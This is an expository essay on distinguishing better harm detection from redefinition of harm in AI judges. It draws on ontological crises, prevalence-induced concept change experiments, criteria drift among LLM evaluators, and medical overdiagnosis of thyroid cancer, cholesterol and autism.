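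London and Mohseni prove a related result about choice. If an agent might discover that the parts of its best option differ in value, it can expect to gain by refining that option, provided that refinement doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff. The agent can then choose the better part instead of accepting the average. An AI that measures harm cannot choose which part a person is in, but it still loses information if it averages over good and bad cases before deciding whether anyone is below the baseline.

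The derivation doesn't require everyone to have the same baseline, as long as the average gap between baseline and value stays the same. But it fails for some definitions of harm, such as the formula in *Quantifying Harm*. Suppose everyone in a category is at 9, the default is 10, and the alternative would have left them at 10 on average. The formula gives each person a harm of 1. Now suppose the AI learns that the alternative would have left half of them at 8 and half at 12. The people who would have been at 8 are not harmed, and those who would have been at 12 are harmed by only 1, because the formula doesn't count anything above the default. Average harm falls to 0.5.

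### Withdrawn verdicts and moving averages

The number of people judged to be harmed can fall even when total harm cannot. Suppose an AI values the situation of people going through a divorce at 8, against a baseline of 10, so it judges each of them to be harmed by 2. A better model then shows that half of them are at 5, while the other half are relieved to be leaving their marriages and are at 11. The AI no longer judges the people at 11 to be harmed, but its estimate of the harm to each of the others rises to 5. For 100 people, the number judged to be harmed falls from 100 to 50, while total harm rises from 200 to 250. An overseer who tracks only one of these figures could misunderstand what has changed.

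The third row of this table shows a different kind of change:

| Old value | New values, in equal shares | New average | People harmed | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 and 15 | 11 | none → half | 0 → 1.5 |
| 8 | 5 and 11 | 8 | all → half | 2 → 2.5 |
| 11 | 7 and 9 | 8 | none → all | 0 → 2 |

In the third row, the AI splits a category that it used to value at 11 into parts worth 7 and 9. The average has fallen to 8, so splitting alone cannot explain the new verdicts. The AI may have believed that most people who live alone see friends every day, and then found out that few of them do, which would be better detection. Or it may have known this all along and come to place more weight on companionship, which would be redefinition. Both produce the same numbers, so we cannot tell from the model which has happened.

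The AI might also have been wrong about how common each situation is. If it keeps the values 7 and 15 but learns that seven-eighths of people who live alone are lonely, the average again falls to 8. The AI would then have corrected a factual error without changing how it values anyone's life.

The average can also stay the same when the AI's values change, so a steady average does not rule out redefinition. Suppose the AI has always known which people living alone have friends nearby and has valued all of them at 11. It then starts to care more about friendship, and raises its value for those with friends to 15 and lowers it for the others to 7. If the groups are equally large, the average is still 11, and the numbers match those in the first row of the table. The averaging condition can therefore show only that a change needs further explanation.

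A long series of splits may be a little more informative. An AI that follows London and Mohseni's principle does not expect its averages to fall. If they fall in one category after another, either the AI was too optimistic about people's lives or its values are shifting. But a single mistake, such as overestimating how often people see their friends, could cause many of these falls.

### When the old values do not fit the new categories

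So far, each new category has been part of an old one. A better model of people might instead abandon the old categories. An *ontology* is the set of things and states that a model represents. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes what can happen when an AI replaces its ontology. In his example, an AI that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so its goal would no longer determine which states are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

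A welfare model could run into the same problem. Suppose an AI defines harm as stopping people from getting what they want, and then adopts a psychological theory in which people have many competing impulses and no single set of wants. The AI may predict their behaviour much better. But its old definition of harm doesn't specify which impulses matter, so the definition can't be used to determine whether someone who gives in to one impulse and frustrates another has been harmed.

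De Blanc proposes to translate the old values into the new ontology. His method tries to match new states to old ones so that each model predicts the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible. Each new state then takes its value from the old state or states it matches. He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, but it actually has five. The best match from ten runs pairs each end with its counterpart and divides the middle position about equally between two old ones. The right-hand end keeps all of its value, as it should.

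The example is easy because the agent can recognize the end of the corridor in both models. If it had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same match would have given the new middle position about half the value of the goal, though nobody chose that value. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

This kind of translation can also prevent an AI from detecting harm. If a new category is part of an old one, the obvious match is that old category. Lonely people who live alone and contented people who live alone would then both receive the old value of 11. The AI would measure no harm in either group, even though it could now tell them apart.

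The values of 7 and 15 must therefore come from somewhere other than the old value of 11. If the AI always judged lives by how people feel, 11 was an estimate, and the AI reached the new values by applying the same standard to better information. But if a developer simply assigned 11 to living alone and the AI had no deeper standard, 7 and 15 are new value judgments, even though their average is still 11. An overseer has to know what the original value was based on to decide whether a refinement is better detection.

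*Concept extrapolation* is another approach to values that no longer fit. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023) defines it as extending a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Its example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. This definition worked because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Once surgeons could stop a patient's heart and restart it, a stopped heart no longer always came with the other two signs. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who were still alive.

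Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown *model splintering*, or *value splintering* when it makes a goal or a measure of value invalid. The concept of harm could splinter in this way, because frustrated wishes and misery usually occur together, but someone like the deceived clerk has one without the other. An AI that meets such a person has to decide which of the two counts as harm. Franklin and colleagues want the AI to preserve the concept's meaning, but they do not say how to measure how much of it each choice preserves.

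An AI's old criterion may also have been wrong from the start. Franklin and colleagues mention a medical classifier that researchers believed could detect a collapsed lung, but it was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. Similarly, an AI trained on the records of people who received help might learn to detect help instead of harm. If a later version also identified people in distress whom nobody had helped, its criterion would be closer to what its developers meant by harm. Comparing it only with the earlier version would make this improvement look like an unwanted redefinition.

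### What an AI's behaviour reveals about the harm it perceives

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an overseer can learn about an AI, including what it considers harmful, by watching its decisions. They assume that the AI has an internal causal model and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate. For harm, they also assume that each outcome is either a success or a failure, that the overseer can observe which, and that the baseline decision is given. Perceived harm is then the share of cases in which, according to the AI's model, the actual decision fails but the baseline would have succeeded.

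They prove that behaviour places limits on this share but does not determine it exactly. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so the overseer can learn how often each decision succeeds, but not how often one would have succeeded where the other failed.

The limits printed in the theorem do not fit the authors' own definition, however. If both decisions always succeed, the printed formula gives a harm of 1, although nobody could be worse off. The formula instead gives the correct range for the share of cases in which both decisions would succeed. Working directly from the definition, with *s₀* as the success rate of the baseline and *s* as that of the actual decision, gives this range:

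max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ perceived harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s)

In the example of the two treatments, 80% of patients survive with either treatment and 50% survive without treatment. The corrected range is 0% to 20%, which includes both the 0% that Richens and colleagues calculate for Treatment 1 and the 10% they calculate for Treatment 2. Survival rates alone therefore cannot show which figure the AI believes. The printed formula would give a range of 30% to 50%, even though only 20% of treated patients die.

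The range can still be useful. If 99% of treated patients survive, an AI with accurate beliefs cannot think that the treatment harms more than 1% of them compared with the baseline. The AI's choice of treatment adds little information. Richens and colleagues show that an AI that only maximizes expected utility is willing to cause more harm in return for an equal increase in benefit. It would be indifferent between Treatment 1 and Treatment 2, so its choice would not reveal how much harm it thought either one did.

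The theorem also assumes that the AI's utility is the one the overseer observes and that the baseline is known, both of which an overseer would need to check. Bellot and colleagues separately consider an AI whose learned idea of a patient's health differs from the measure its developers intended. If nothing is known about how the two are related, past behaviour places no limits on which treatment the AI will prefer in new circumstances. Some limits are possible if one can assume, for example, that the AI usually regards a patient as healthy when the patient is healthy by the intended measure. But an overseer who suspects that an update has redefined harm has reason to doubt that assumption.

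## Experiments on human and AI judges whose criteria move

An overseer watching an AI at work rarely sees it judge the same case twice. In an experiment, researchers choose the cases, so they can show a judge identical ones at the start and end of a session. If the judge's verdict on the same case changes, better detection is an unlikely explanation. Psychologists have run such experiments on people, and computer scientists have begun to run related ones on AI systems.

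### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known series of experiments. In the first of its seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, for half a second each. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students pressed a key to say whether each one was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell, and stayed at 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

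The first group judged each shade the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly those with shades in the middle of the range. Levari and colleagues used the term *prevalence-induced concept change* for this tendency to widen a category when clear examples of it become rare.

Four more studies with dots tested how robust the effect was. Telling students in advance that blue dots would become less common did not prevent it. A sudden drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, students grew less willing to call a dot blue.

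In the third study, the researchers asked some students to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. They made the same request of another group and also promised $10 to the five most consistent participants. Both groups still shifted. Levari and colleagues report how much the concept of blue widened as curves and statistical model coefficients, not as a single percentage. The coefficient compares the change in a group's answers over the session with the change in the steady group's answers. It was 22.0 for students with no special instructions, 27.8 for those only asked to be consistent, and 15.3 for those also offered the chance to win money. Payment seems to have helped somewhat, but the request alone went with a larger shift than no request. An overseer should not count on human raters to hold a standard steady just because they are instructed to.

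The last two studies used judgments closer to harm. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces looked threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see milder faces as threats. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had rated from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

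A proposal to make people itch is equally ethical whatever other proposals are reviewed with it, so these results look like redefinition. Levari and colleagues do not claim that a shifting standard is always a mistake. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas can sensibly start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. For most purposes harm is like assault in this respect, since whether a patient is harmed should not depend on how badly off the other people in the waiting room are.

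Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, used the same design with descriptions of people. A sample of more than 1,000 people in Germany first rated how far each description indicated mental illness. Then 138 students judged 240 of them, including "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw". When descriptions of clear illness became rare, the students more often classified the remaining descriptions as illness.

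The effect was small, though, and only just statistically significant. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had about a 65% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. All the participants were students, and the experiment lasted a single session. The experiment makes it plausible that people's standards for mental suffering move in this way, but it is weaker evidence than the studies with dots, and it cannot show how far clinicians' standards move over a career.

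### Why a category widens

One explanation is *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. In this theory, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen.

Suppose a personnel officer scores incidents between colleagues for severity. In her first year she sees eleven, scored 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the clerk's exclusion from lunch scores 40. That is 40% of the way up the range and worse than four of the ten other incidents, so its range score and rank score are both 0.4. If she averages the two and counts anything above 0.5 as harm, the exclusion does not count as harm.

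The next year, most of the serious incidents have stopped. The scores still run from 0 to 100, but eight of the other ten incidents are now milder than the clerk's exclusion. The exclusion's range score is still 0.4, but its rank score is 0.8, so the average rises to 0.6 and the officer counts the clerk as harmed. If the worst incident that year had been a violent assault scored at 400 instead of 100, the range score would have been 0.1 and the average 0.45, and the officer would again have counted him as unharmed.

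Levari tested this prediction in a 2022 study. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that he found the effect shrank or disappeared when the range of the rarer category expanded at the same time. The officer has in one sense followed the same rule all along, like an AI that always sets a patient's default at whatever he is used to. But if her employer wanted verdicts that depended only on how each person was faring, she has not given them, because her criterion for harm moves whenever the mix of incidents does.

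People's perception may change, as well as the point at which they draw the line. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes a task in which people rated how similar colours were, without sorting them into categories. Their ratings differed depending on whether the two colour categories were equally common or one made up 90% of the items. So a student who calls a purplish dot blue may be applying her old idea of blue to a dot that now looks bluer to her. Similarly, an overseer who sees an AI's verdicts move with the mix of cases would have to ask whether the AI now represents each case differently.

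The effect also depends on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor cite work by Devine and colleagues in which it appeared in judgments of body size for women but not for men. According to the later study's title, changes in the prevalence of muscular bodies, but not thin ones, biased young men's judgments. That fits Albrecht and Spektor's suggestion that learned social ideals influence where the effect appears. If so, the effect may be especially hard to predict in judgments of harm, because people learn very different norms for different kinds of harm.

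*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* reports that older people's criteria shifted less than younger people's, for both colours and ethical judgments. In a computational model, a tendency to repeat earlier responses explained part of the difference, so steady judgments can come from habit rather than a firm grasp of the concept.

### Feedback and the measurement of a shift

Studies of people searching for rare targets had long found the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. In one simulation of airport baggage screening, people missed many more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues traced at least part of this conflict to whether people are told if their answers are right, in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021).

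Lyu and colleagues had 51 people judge whether dots were blue in two sessions, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People became more willing to call a dot blue when they got no feedback, and less willing when they did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes" more. They think people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and so become more cautious about saying "yes".

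The experiment also used a standard method for separating a judge's skill from the judge's readiness to say "yes". *Signal detection theory* starts from the hit rate *H*, the share of real targets that someone identifies, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of non-targets that the person wrongly identifies as targets. It then calculates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the judge is better at telling targets from non-targets, and a lower *c* means that the judge says "yes" more readily. Suppose three judges each assess 100 people who are harmed and 100 who are not:

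| Judge | Harmed people flagged | Unharmed people flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Looser | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sharper | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The looser and sharper judges both find 84 of the 100 harmed people. The original judge flags 100 people in total, and the looser judge flags 134. The sharper judge also flags 100, because the additional harmed people it finds are offset by fewer false alarms. An AI can therefore get better at detecting harm without reporting more of it.

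In Lyu and colleagues' results, *d′*, which measures how well participants could tell the colours apart, stayed about the same, while *c* moved down without feedback and up with it. Calculating these measures requires correct answers, which Lyu and colleagues supplied by treating everything on one side of the midpoint as blue. Levari and colleagues had declined to calculate them because they saw no objectively correct answer to whether a given dot is blue or a given proposal acceptable. An overseer who wants to use the method on harm has to settle the disputed cases first. Even then, a lower *c* could mean that the judge has a wider idea of harm or only that the judge has become more afraid of missing a case.

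Feedback had some lasting effect in a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots. People who had the session with feedback first did not widen the category in the session without it, and kept something like the stricter standard they had just learned. This suggests that correcting human raters early may limit later widening, though it may also leave them too strict.

### A neural network that did not widen its category

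Albrecht and Spektor ran a simple test of whether AI judges drift as people do. They used a *long short-term memory* network, a type of neural network that carries information forward from earlier items in a sequence. The network learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, with the boundary at 0.5. In training, numbers above 0.5 made up half of the first 500 items but only a tenth of the last 500. The researchers then tested the network, without feedback, on a sequence in which high numbers were rare.

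The system found only 61% of the items labelled as rare, but 99% of the items it placed in the rare category belonged there. Albrecht and Spektor interpret this as a shift towards the common category, whereas people widen the rare one. They point out that a system trained to minimise errors will tend to favour whatever is common.

But the network learned from correct answers, which are a form of feedback, and people who get feedback also become stricter when targets are rare. Albrecht and Spektor consider their setup comparable to the experiments without feedback, because the network received none during the test. Even so, the network and the people may have differed partly because only the network had learned from corrections.

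The network may not have moved its boundary. In Albrecht and Spektor's setup, the chance that a number *x* gets the rare label is 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))), so numbers near the boundary can get either label. If the test labels were drawn at random with these chances, then among 1,000 items, about 93 of the 100 numbers above 0.5 and 62 of the 900 below it would carry the rare label. A judge with a boundary fixed at 0.5 would identify 93 of those 155 rare items, or 60%, which is almost the same as the network's 61%. The reported test set contains 161 rare items out of 999, which fits random labels much better than a strict cut-off, which would give about 100. When the network labelled an item rare, it was right slightly more often than a fixed boundary would predict, so it may have become a little stricter. The result still counts against human-like widening, but it is weak evidence for a large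 shift in the opposite direction.

A network this small also differs greatly from the large language models that now judge harm in practice, and Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex systems might behave differently. How a language model is set up probably matters as much as its architecture. If it judges each case in a separate session and its parameters stay fixed, the mix of other cases cannot affect its verdict. Its verdicts could shift if it reads many cases in one long session, or if developers keep retraining it on new ratings from people whose standards have moved.

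### People who find their criteria by grading

The dot experiments assume that people begin with a concept and then change it, but people evaluating AI output often have no settled criteria to begin with. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues came across this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) while testing EvalGen, a tool for developers who want one AI to grade another's answers. EvalGen suggests plain-language criteria, which the developer can edit, and generates automatic checks for each. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of answers as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

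Nine professionals who work with language models tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Even those who graded some answers before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* and concluded that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging any outputs.

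An overseer who starts without a settled criterion has a more basic problem than one whose standard slides, because nobody can check whether the criterion has changed. Suppose a developer asks an AI to flag "upsetting" replies, then reads a polite reply that tells a grieving man to look on the bright side, and adds dismissiveness to her list. She may have discovered what she already meant by "upsetting", or she may have extended its meaning. Regrading the earlier replies would at least make her grades consistent with one another. Otherwise, later totals will rise partly because she graded the second batch by a broader standard.

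A study of nine people on one task cannot show how common criteria drift is. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for it in two other fields, nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria for three tasks per field, first after seeing only the prompt and again after seeing an AI's output.

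The criteria changed between the two stages, as in the earlier study. They also converged, because all three sources now wrote criteria about features present in the output. Experts tended to react to errors in the output and ordinary users to gaps, but the language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on language models alone could produce criteria that fit flawed answers too closely.

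This convergence suggests that some criteria drift is a response to the particular outputs people see. A dietitian who reads a meal plan that includes grapefruit may add a rule about foods that interact with medicines. Had the plan contained no such food, she might never have written the rule, although she would have endorsed it if asked. In that case the plan only reminded her of a value she already held. To distinguish this from a real change in values, researchers could give different outputs to groups of similar experts, then ask everyone which criteria on the combined list they endorse. If the groups endorse the same criteria, the outputs affected what they thought to mention, but if each group endorses only its own additions, the outputs affected what they valued.

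### How far an AI follows the definition it is given

Overseers can try to avoid these problems by giving an AI a written definition. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how much control this provides. They had nine language models each judge 1,000 messages from each of five collections of online text, under several sets of instructions. People had already labelled the toxic or hateful content in each collection, but they used different definitions. Some definitions covered only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, while others covered any disruptive behaviour in a game.

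Given only the task's name, the models agreed with the labels 80.3% of the time on average. Adding the collection's definition raised this to 82.0%. Across definitions, examples and automatically refined prompts, the models corrected only 34.8% of their original mistakes. Better instructions fixed about a fifth of the wrong answers in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence, compared with about half of those with 60 to 70% confidence. Casanova and colleagues attribute this to concepts that the models formed in training and that instructions only partly override.

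The models' judgments did change, however, when the researchers substituted a definition from a different collection. Narrow definitions of hate speech made the models flag too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the broadest definition, of toxicity in gaming, made them flag too many, by 13 points. The wording of the definition alone can therefore move the share of flagged messages by roughly 25 points. This is a clear case of redefinition in AI judges, because the models had learned nothing new about people in between.

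An overseer could not have spotted the change from the models' reported confidence. It averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, and was highest under a narrow definition that belonged to a different collection. Casanova and colleagues explain that a model's reported confidence reflects how certain it is given its instructions, not whether those instructions are right. An AI whose criterion for harm has changed in training may similarly report its new verdicts as confidently as its old ones.

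Asking each model to describe in its own words what makes content toxic was more informative. The researchers measured how closely each description resembled each collection's definition. Models whose descriptions were closer tended to judge that collection more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the collections. A model's description is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence of the criterion it applies.

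These results may not generalize far, because none of the nine models is current and newer ones may follow definitions more closely. The labels also reflect each collection's policy on what is toxic, which may not be correct. One of the substituted definitions of hate speech led to slightly better agreement with the labels than the proper definitions did, and Casanova and colleagues suggest that some collections' labels may fit another definition better than the one stated. Toxicity also differs from harm to a person, since a toxic message may harm nobody and a polite one can do real damage. A system's criterion for toxicity may therefore be more or less stable than its criterion for harm.

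### When AI judges and clinicians disagree

A detailed scoring guide leaves less room for a judge's own concept than a short definition does. VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, uses such a guide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the test's AI judge with clinicians on 90 conversations they generated between chatbots and simulated users. Three clinicians and the AI judge independently used the guide to rate each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user towards human help.

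The main finding was that the clinicians largely agreed with one another and with the AI judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another. They were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings and split two to one on 113. The AI judge scored 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. A majority verdict is easier to agree with because it removes some of the quirks of individual raters, so the higher score does not show that the AI is a better judge than a clinician.

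The researchers and clinicians work for Spring Health, a mental health company that hosts the test's code, so independent groups have reason to repeat the study. It shows that an AI can apply a detailed written guide much as clinicians do. Because everyone used the same guide, it cannot show what the AI would count as unsafe without one. The test also assesses only how a chatbot behaves, which is a narrower question than whether a person has been harmed.

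When an AI judge and clinicians do disagree, the ratings alone do not show why. Suppose a user mentions that she has given her dog to her sister, and the chatbot only asks what breed it is. The AI judge rates this reply as a dangerous failure to notice risk, but the clinicians see no problem. Giving away a beloved pet can be a sign of suicidal intent, and the AI may have recognized this sign while the clinicians overlooked it in a long conversation. Or the clinicians may have noticed the remark and judged it too weak a sign to require a response, while the AI applies a lower threshold.

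The clinicians' own disagreements are just as hard to interpret. One clinician may dissent because she missed a line or because she read the guide differently. If she changes her rating when a colleague points out the line, she had probably missed it, but if she had already considered it and keeps her rating, they more likely disagree about the criterion. A figure such as 0.77 combines both kinds of disagreement. If an update brings an AI's score closer to the clinicians', the AI may now detect what they detect, or it may have adopted their threshold.

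### An experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, improves an AI's model of human minds and then measures whether its criterion for harm has moved. The study by Casanova and colleagues comes closest, but it changed the definition and left the models' knowledge of people the same. To run the missing experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model on further evidence about how people think and feel, leave another copy without that training, and give both the same instructions about harm.

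Both copies would then judge two versions of each case, one that states how the person feels and what she wants, and one that leaves the model to infer it. If the trained copy finds more harm than the other copy only when it has to infer people's states, it has probably become better at detecting harm. If it also finds more harm when the description states everything relevant, its criterion has probably changed.

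The training material would be the difficult part. Diaries, novels and therapy records contain much evidence about minds, but they are full of opinions about who has hurt whom. A model trained on them could learn a new standard of harm along with new knowledge of people. Researchers would have to remove those opinions first, or train a third copy of the model on the opinions alone to see how much they change the verdicts.

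## Medical records: more disease found or more called disease

Medical records sometimes approximate the missing experiment by accident. Doctors write down their diagnostic criteria and date each revision, hospitals know when they started using a better scanner, and registrars count deaths whether or not anyone diagnosed the disease. Researchers can therefore often tell whether a rise in diagnoses began with a new instrument or a new definition, and then check whether the extra patients benefited from being diagnosed.

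Overdiagnosis means making people into patients unnecessarily. Brodersen, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) distinguish two causes in *Overdiagnosis*. *Overdetection* is finding abnormalities that would never have caused harm, because they don't grow, grow too slowly to matter in the person's lifetime, or clear up by themselves. *Overdefinition* is widening what counts as disease, either by lowering a threshold without evidence that this helps people or by including people with ambiguous or very mild symptoms.

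Rogers and Mintzker (2016), in *Getting clearer on overdiagnosis*, make a similar distinction. In *maldetection*, even the best available test cannot separate harmful cases of a disease from harmless ones. In *misclassification*, the diagnostic threshold includes many people who have no harmful disease. They find misclassification in conditions that doctors diagnose from measurements such as blood levels or from what patients report. An AI that infers people's welfare from what they write also depends heavily on self-reports.

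All four terms describe mistakes, so they combine the question of how the extra cases arose with the question of whether finding them did any good:

| | New patients benefit | New patients do not benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Same criterion, better instrument | useful detection | overdetection |
| Wider criterion | justified redefinition | overdefinition |

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's government funded a national cancer screening programme, and doctors began to scan the necks of many people who had no symptoms. *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis* (Bandovas, Leal and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors had previously identified most patients through a visible lump, symptoms of pressure in the neck or a routine physical examination, and that ultrasound let them find and sample growths as small as 2 millimetres.

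Between 1999 and 2008 the rate of new thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 6.4-fold, according to Brodersen and colleagues. About 95% of the tumours measured less than 20 millimetres, and the death rate from thyroid cancer hardly changed. Bandovas and colleagues report a 15-fold increase for one type, papillary thyroid cancer, with no change in deaths.

These overdiagnosed tumours met the accepted criteria for cancer under the microscope, so they were not false positives, which are suspicious results that further investigation shows not to be disease. Doctors found more cases that met the same criteria. This was better detection of cancer but not of harm, because the criteria describe cells, which are an imperfect guide to what will happen to the patient.

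Flat death rates are strong evidence of overdetection, but not proof. Thyroid cancer might really have become more common while early treatment prevented the additional deaths. But the two trends would have had to cancel out almost exactly, and a real increase would not explain why nearly all the tumours were small.

The share of overdiagnosed cases is less certain. Bandovas and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.7% to 99.9% of all thyroid cancers diagnosed in South Korea were overdiagnosed. If diagnoses rise 15-fold and the disease does not become more common, the additional cases make up 14 of every 15 diagnoses, or about 93%. The higher estimate can be right only if most of the cancers that doctors would have found even without the screening boom were harmless too.

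Diagnosing a harmless tumour could cause harm by leading to treatment. Bandovas and colleagues put the risk of underactive parathyroid glands, which lie beside the thyroid, at 11% after unnecessary thyroid removal, and the risk of paralysis of a vocal cord at 2%.

A better test could change what counts as a correct diagnosis. Brodersen and colleagues suggest that if a new marker could perfectly identify which tumours will progress, diagnosing cancer in someone whose tumour will not progress might count as a misdiagnosis. Doctors would then have refined the category of cancer and withdrawn some diagnoses that were correct by the old standard.

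An AI could overdetect harm in a similar way. Suppose it learns that people who send many messages at three in the morning sometimes become depressed, and it reports everyone who does so. Its observations may be accurate even if most of these people would have been fine. Unlike a tumour that never causes symptoms, though, a miserable week is bad for the person while it lasts, even if it passes without help. Overdetection is therefore a greater danger for an AI that reports warning signs than for one that reports present suffering.

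### Lower thresholds for cholesterol and diabetes

In the late 1990s, American professional societies lowered the threshold for abnormal total cholesterol from 240 to 200 milligrams per decilitre. Bandovas and colleagues report that this immediately made 42 million more people in the United States eligible for treatment. This is a clear case of redefinition, because neither people's cholesterol levels nor the accuracy of laboratory tests had changed.

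Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis*, show how sensitive such totals are to the cut-off. They used measurements of American adults from 2017 to 2020:

| Measurement | Higher cut-off | Share of adults | Lower cut-off | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol, mg/dl | 240 | 10% | 200 | 35% |
| Fasting glucose, mg/dl | 126 | 12% | 100 | 61% |
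| Systolic blood pressure, mm Hg | 140 | 14% | 120 | 50% |

The effect of lowering a diagnostic threshold depends on how many people are just below it. Lowering the cholesterol cut-off from 240 to 220 adds 10% of adults to those diagnosed, going from 220 to 200 adds another 15%, and going from 200 to 180 adds another 19%. Similarly, if many people have mild troubles just short of an AI's threshold for harm, a small shift in the threshold is enough to cause a large rise in reports, so an overseer can't infer from the rise that the threshold has moved far.

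Lowering a diagnostic threshold can be justified. A cholesterol level matters because of the heart disease it may lead to, so any cut-off is an approximation of an underlying standard, roughly "high enough for treatment to help". If a trial shows that people with a cholesterol level of 220 benefit from treatment, doctors who lower the cut-off to include them are applying the same standard to new evidence. If doctors lower it without such evidence, they are either relaxing the standard or guessing that treatment would help.

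Evidence from one group may not justify a new threshold for everyone. Bandovas and colleagues write that supporters of a lower threshold for high blood pressure relied on the SPRINT trial. Its participants had systolic pressures of at least 130 but also a high risk of heart disease for other reasons. Trials in people with similar blood pressure but lower overall risk found no benefit from treatment.

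This problem is common with milder cases, because the benefit of a treatment usually shrinks with the patient's risk while its side effects do not. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and seriously harms 1 in every 100 people who take it. If 100 people with a 20% risk take it, it prevents five heart attacks and seriously harms one person, on average. If their risk is 2%, it prevents half a heart attack on average and still seriously harms one person.

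Tikkinen and colleagues report that wider criteria for diabetes in pregnancy doubled the number of women diagnosed without improving the health of mothers or babies, and they cite a randomized trial of screening. Such evidence is powerful because random assignment should make the groups equally healthy on average. If one group then has twice as many diagnoses, the cause is almost certainly the method of diagnosis.

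A result for all the women in a trial can still miss a benefit to a few of them. Suppose the wider criteria raise diagnoses from 8 to 16 in every 100 women, and treatment cuts the risk of a complication from 20% to 15% among the eight additional patients. The rate for all 100 women then falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which even a large trial could easily fail to detect. The finding is evidence against a large benefit from the wider criteria, but it does not rule out a small one.

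Changing the baseline can also redefine a disease. Doctors used to diagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, by comparing a patient's breathing with the normal range for people of the same age, sex, height and ethnicity. An international guideline replaced this with one fixed ratio for everybody. According to Bandovas and colleagues, the new criterion gave twice as many cases in England and Wales as the old ones. The choice of baseline also matters in kidney disease, which Rogers and Mintzker use as their example of misclassification. The current definition covers about half of older people, although kidney function normally declines with age. Whether these people are ill depends partly on whether doctors compare them with young people or with others their age.

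### How Californian and Danish researchers divided the rise in autism

Autism combines these problems, because doctors have both changed their criteria and looked harder for cases. The third edition of the American diagnostic manual, published in 1980, required a lack of responsiveness to others, gross deficits in language and bizarre responses to the environment, all before the age of 30 months. The 1987 revision required 8 of 16 features and dropped the age limit. The 1994 edition added Asperger's syndrome, and the 2013 edition merged several diagnoses into one spectrum.

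Bandovas and colleagues suggest that these revisions may be a simple explanation for the American increase in autism, from 6.7 cases per 1,000 children in 2000 to 18.5 in 2016. The dates only partly support this, because about two-thirds of the increase had occurred by 2012, when the rate was 14.5, and the next edition of the manual appeared in 2013. The wider criteria of 1994 may have taken years to spread through clinics, but clinicians may also have applied them more loosely or become better at recognizing autism. Bandovas and colleagues acknowledge that more intensive searching could be a subtler cause.

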